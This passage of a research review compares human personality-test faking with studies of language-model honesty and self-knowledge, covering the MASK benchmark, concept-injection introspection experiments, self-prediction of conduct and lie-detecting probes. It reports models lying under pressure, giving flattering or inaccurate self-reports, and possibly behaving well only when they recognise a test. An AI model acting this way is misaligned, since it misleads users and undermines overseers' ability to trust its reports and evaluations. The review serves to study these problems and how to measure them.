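Ren and colleagues reply that models hold beliefs in a limited sense. A model that gives Paris as the capital of France will also send a traveller to Paris if he asks for directions to the capital, so it stores the fact and uses it in different situations. They cite a model trained on the board game Othello that represents the board internally. They also found that larger models' neutral answers were more often consistent. None of this shows that a model believes things as a person does, but comparing neutral and pressured answers requires only a stable neutral answer that the pressured one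 can contradict.

The point about actors is harder to answer. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and chose situations in which the model's words could mislead a real audience. But they assume from the situation that the model intends to mislead, and do not check. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of deception on MASK items, shows how much this matters. In one item, a user's unfinished draft states that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continues the draft. The detector counted this as asserting the falsehood, but the benchmark's judge did not. Eleven of the detector's 13 false alarms on items of this type were disagreements of this kind. People would probably also disagree about whether a human ghostwriter asserts what they write.

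*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with role-play by defining a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie. This definition is clear, but the ordinary assistant is also a role, so a "lie" is an answer given in one role that contradicts the model's answer in another.

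The pressure might also have changed the model's mind, making its answer sincere. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests this by measuring how far models believe a deceptive answer separately from how firmly they commit to it. When three models were asked for false answers, average belief in those answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, while commitment was between 0.21 and 0.52. On MASK and one other benchmark, where nobody asked for falsehoods, two of the models showed a similar gap, and the third gave too few deceptive answers to tell. Most of the false answers therefore do not look like changes of mind.

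A reader who objects to the word "lying" can describe the same result without it. The model gives one answer when asked neutrally and the opposite under pressure, while still giving the first answer elsewhere. Under either description, a user who relies on the answer given under pressure is misled. Calling this lying also suggests blame or a hidden plan, which the benchmark was not designed to detect.

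MASK's method is harder to apply to what a model reports about itself. Testers can treat a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief about the poverty rate, because the model has no reason to misstate the rate unless the prompt supplies one. But if training has rewarded flattering self-descriptions, the model will give them in response to neutral prompts too, like the woman who claims even on an anonymous form that she never gossips. Testers therefore need independent facts about the model to check its answers against.

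### Reports about internal states

A hungry woman knows she is hungry, while her friends have to infer it from her behavior. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Song and colleagues applied the idea to models. By their criterion, a model introspects only if it can learn about its own states more reliably, or with fewer resources, than an outside observer could.

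Some apparent successes fail this criterion. One model seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same text guessed the temperature just as well.

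More direct tests have given mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests the first model used information that its behaviour alone did not reveal. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

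The same survey describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Similarly, the shoppers' choice of stockings depended on position, but they gave other reasons. In both cases the researchers knew the real cause because they had arranged it, but the omission alone does not show whether the respondent was concealing the cause or unaware of it.

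In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed the models' internal states directly. He recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a control text to get a pattern for "all caps". He told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its processing, added the pattern on some trials and asked what it noticed. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. They did so at the start of their replies, before they could have inferred the concept from their own words.

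Suppose a model also reported an injection on 1% of ordinary trials. If half the trials contained one, the model would be right 95% of the time when it reported an injection, but only 55% of the time when it didn't. A report would therefore be much better evidence than the lack of one. Lindsey adds that most of the detail in the reports, such as a remark that the injected thought was "overly intense", may be invented.

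In another experiment, Lindsey put a word into the model's reply that it would not have written, such as "bread". When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, it claimed that it had meant to write the word. This resembles a choice blindness experiment, except that the experimenter can also change the respondent's internal state. The model's account of its intentions depended on an internal record, as an honest account should, but the experimenter could falsify that record.

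Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these results show less than they seem to. Lindsey's design has only normal trials and injected ones, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt itself told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and nobody touched its internal activity. Two openly available models could detect injections in the original design, but they often classified the new trials as injections too. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still failed to separate the two. (Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models cannot introspect.)

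Such a report, like a flag on the SIMS, may show that something is unusual without showing what. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes further evidence that knowing something is unusual is separate from knowing what it is. In one replication, models could tell that something was abnormal but often made up what it was. After a little training, a model detected up to 95.5% of the changes with no false alarms, and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training. Models can therefore learn to report some internal changes accurately, but Singh and colleagues point out that training may build a mechanism for that one task rather than reveal an existing ability.

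### Reports about conduct

Users and regulators mostly want to know how a model will behave, and researchers can compare its behaviour with its self-description. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this for 12 models on nine tests of behaviour. In one test, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated how well its predictions identified the subjects in which it gave way most often.

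The table gives the average correlation with a model's measured behaviour for six ways of predicting it.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 |
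| Other models on themselves, shown the items (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself was almost useless for predicting its behaviour, and its answers about itself predicted that behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The fifth row is weaker evidence against self-descriptions than it looks, because the average of several models' answers contains less random error than one model's. A fairer comparison matched each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models'. The newest commercial models did not do detectably better than the small ones.

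Models mostly do badly on the same exam subjects, so only about 4% of the measurable variation in test accuracy was specific to a model, which left little self-knowledge to test for. On tests where a model has to follow a policy while acting as, for example, a customer-service agent, about 97% of the variation was specific to a model, yet self-descriptions predicted behaviour poorly there too. The models were shown only the opening of these long interactions, which may partly explain the poor predictions.

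Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the models knew more than they admitted. They used the list experiment from survey research, in which respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. This lets someone admit to theft without anyone being able to tell. If the models had been hiding accurate self-knowledge, this format should have brought some of it out, but it did not help where direct questions had failed.

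There was one sign of concealment. On a test of misuse under pressure, models flatly denied that they would misbehave when the question named them or any other model, but gave informative answers about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models also estimated their own rates at an average of 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. This looks like faking good, but the information missing from their answers about themselves was general knowledge of AI agents, and a person who sincerely thinks he is better than average would show the same difference. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

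Studies with personality questionnaires have reached similar results. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty, social bias and conformity. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, so only about one link in eight met both criteria. The human pattern is a somewhat unfair standard, because a model's self-report could predict its behaviour in a different way. A second result avoids this problem. When a prompt told the models to be agreeable, their agreeableness scores rose sharply, but they gave in to a user's contrary opinion no more than before.

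Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, used people's impressions as an outside check on chatbots' self-reports, much as psychologists use friends' ratings. They built 500 chatbots with different personality designs and had people talk to them. The chatbots' scores on personality questionnaires correlated only weakly with the personalities people perceived. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' questionnaire answers with how likely they are to give particular replies to realistic requests, and also finds low agreement.

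### Do the human conditions hold?

The theory behind validity scales assumes that a liar, such as the man hiding his speeding convictions, has a view of himself that differs from the answers he ticks. It is doubtful that models have such a view. Contreras found that models gave nearly the same questionnaire answers on repeated runs, but their ranking on the questionnaire was almost unrelated to their ranking when the items described situations and the models had to choose what to do (a correlation of −0.07). The consistency seems to come from the questionnaire as much as from the model.

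Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason. Training can teach a model to report on what is in the single pass that computes a reply. But how often the model gives way to users across thousands of conversations depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and no single pass contains that rate. If Blandfort and Pawar are right, a model that describes itself as steadfast cannot find the rate in the pass that produces its answer. The answer would be more like the shopper's explanation of her stockings than the speeding driver's lie. The suggestion is untested, and Lindsey's experiments show that models can sometimes report a momentary state.

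A T score also requires a reference population, and a group of models can go out of date much faster than the MMPI's original Minnesotans did. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models keep a position set by the researchers when a user pushes against it, began with 60 models in June 2026. By 22 September the researchers could no longer run six of them, and three of the four they added had come out that day. Models are also less independent of one another than 60 people chosen from the public, because many learn from overlapping text and some are versions of one another. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models share a picture of how AI assistants behave, so a self-description that is typical of models may be a mistake they have in common.

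Validity scales also assume that the respondent has not studied them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, examined 21 models and four popular questionnaires, including a standard Big Five inventory. The models had memorised items and could adjust their answers to reach a score the researchers specified. Many models' training data probably also includes psychological test manuals and papers about faking, so a model may have learned how lie scales work.

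Whether models use this knowledge without being asked is a separate question. Researchers can avoid memorised items by writing new ones, as Contreras did, but a model can still apply the general lesson that claiming too much virtue looks suspicious. In the coaching experiments on people, a general warning was often enough to help fakers avoid detection.

### Training as coaching

Training also affects models' self-reports more directly. After learning from a large body of text, a chatbot goes through further training that rewards some replies over others, including replies about itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared six models before and after this stage. Afterward, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less between runs. These changes resemble what a lawyer would want from coaching a client for a psychological examination.

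Training does not always change a model's behaviour in the same way as its self-description. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, measured traits by the advice models chose to give in 8,000 everyday situations. Further training raised agreeableness on this test too but lowered openness, whereas the trained models in the questionnaire study described themselves as more open. The two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. Contreras hypothesises that training produces a coherent "helpful assistant" self-presentation without making behaviour match it.

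Training a model differs from coaching a claimant because training changes the model itself. A coached claimant knows what happened in the accident, and the lawyer's advice does not change how ill he is. But a model that learns to describe itself as agreeable may also become more agreeable, and then the description is true. Blandfort and Pawar met the same problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their self-knowledge. The models' predictions improved for the kind of question used in training, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before training.

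Training may be more like upbringing. Someone whose parents praised her whenever she called herself honest may become honest or may only learn to say she is, but either way she is not lying when she writes it on a form. Testers therefore cannot conclude that a model is concealing something just because it was trained to describe itself a certain way.

### Audiences and outside standards

Paulhus's inference from public and anonymous answers only partly applies to language models. Models give more flattering answers when a prompt looks like a personality test, but the prompt that indicates the audience also affects which role the model plays and which information it uses. An answer may therefore change because the role changed, as in the headteacher's case, and this may be much more common in models than in people.

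An outside standard is easier to obtain for models than for people, because a researcher can give a model thousands of tasks and record what it does. But a model may behave differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves carefully in tests and carelessly elsewhere, a careful self-description will match its test results but be wrong about its behaviour outside them. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "ABC Company" in their prompts because these could make a prompt look like a test. Blandfort and Pawar found that the newest models almost never misbehaved in some tests, but warn that their controls cannot detect evaluation awareness, so the models may have behaved well because they recognised the tests.

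Researchers can also check a model's self-reports against a standard that shares the model's mistakes. Contreras found that self-reports of responsiveness, the tendency to adapt and engage, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models and at 0.18 with ratings by people. A company that used only language models as judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. It would have made the same error as a psychologist who validates one malingering test against another that wrongly flags the same honest patients.

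### What a tester can do with a model

A tester can restart a language model with no memory of the first conversation, whereas a person's first attempt at a test affects the second. She can therefore collect 30 answers to one item and see which of them are accidents. She can also ask the same model about its rule-breaking with and without a sentence stating that its developer will read the answer. A psychologist making this kind of comparison with the headteacher has to wait a month and hope that nothing else has changed. With the model, the sentence is the only difference, so it must have caused any consistent change in the answers, though the tester still has to work out how.

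MASK can supply the comparison group that most faking studies lack, because its neutral questions identify items on which a model is sincerely wrong. Its pressure prompts produce false statements that contradict the model's answers to the neutral questions. Researchers can therefore test whether a lie detector responds to lying or to any false statement. To do the same for self-descriptions, they would need to measure the model's behaviour first, as Blandfort and Pawar did, and then ask the model about it in neutral and pressured conditions.

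A researcher can also examine and change a model's internal activity while it answers. Singh and colleagues point out that researchers can observe all of a model's internal computations, whereas people who study human self-knowledge have to infer mechanisms from behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adding a pattern associated with honesty to the activity of Llama-3.3-70B raised its honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Psychologists cannot do this to a job applicant. The result shows that researchers can find something inside the model that affects whether it contradicts its neutral answers.

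Detecting lies from a model's internal activity is harder than changing that activity. Researchers usually train a probe, a simple program that learns to tell activity during honest answers from activity during dishonest ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* evaluates eight earlier probes and a new one on models playing characters who deny well-known facts, and its subtitle lists role-play failures and spurious correlations among the problems. The paper leaves out every question that the model gets wrong under neutral conditions, which is reasonable for testing whether probes can recover what a model knows. But this also excludes sincere mistakes, as studies of instructed faking do. A probe that responded to any false statement, believed or not, could score as well on such data as one that responded only to lies.
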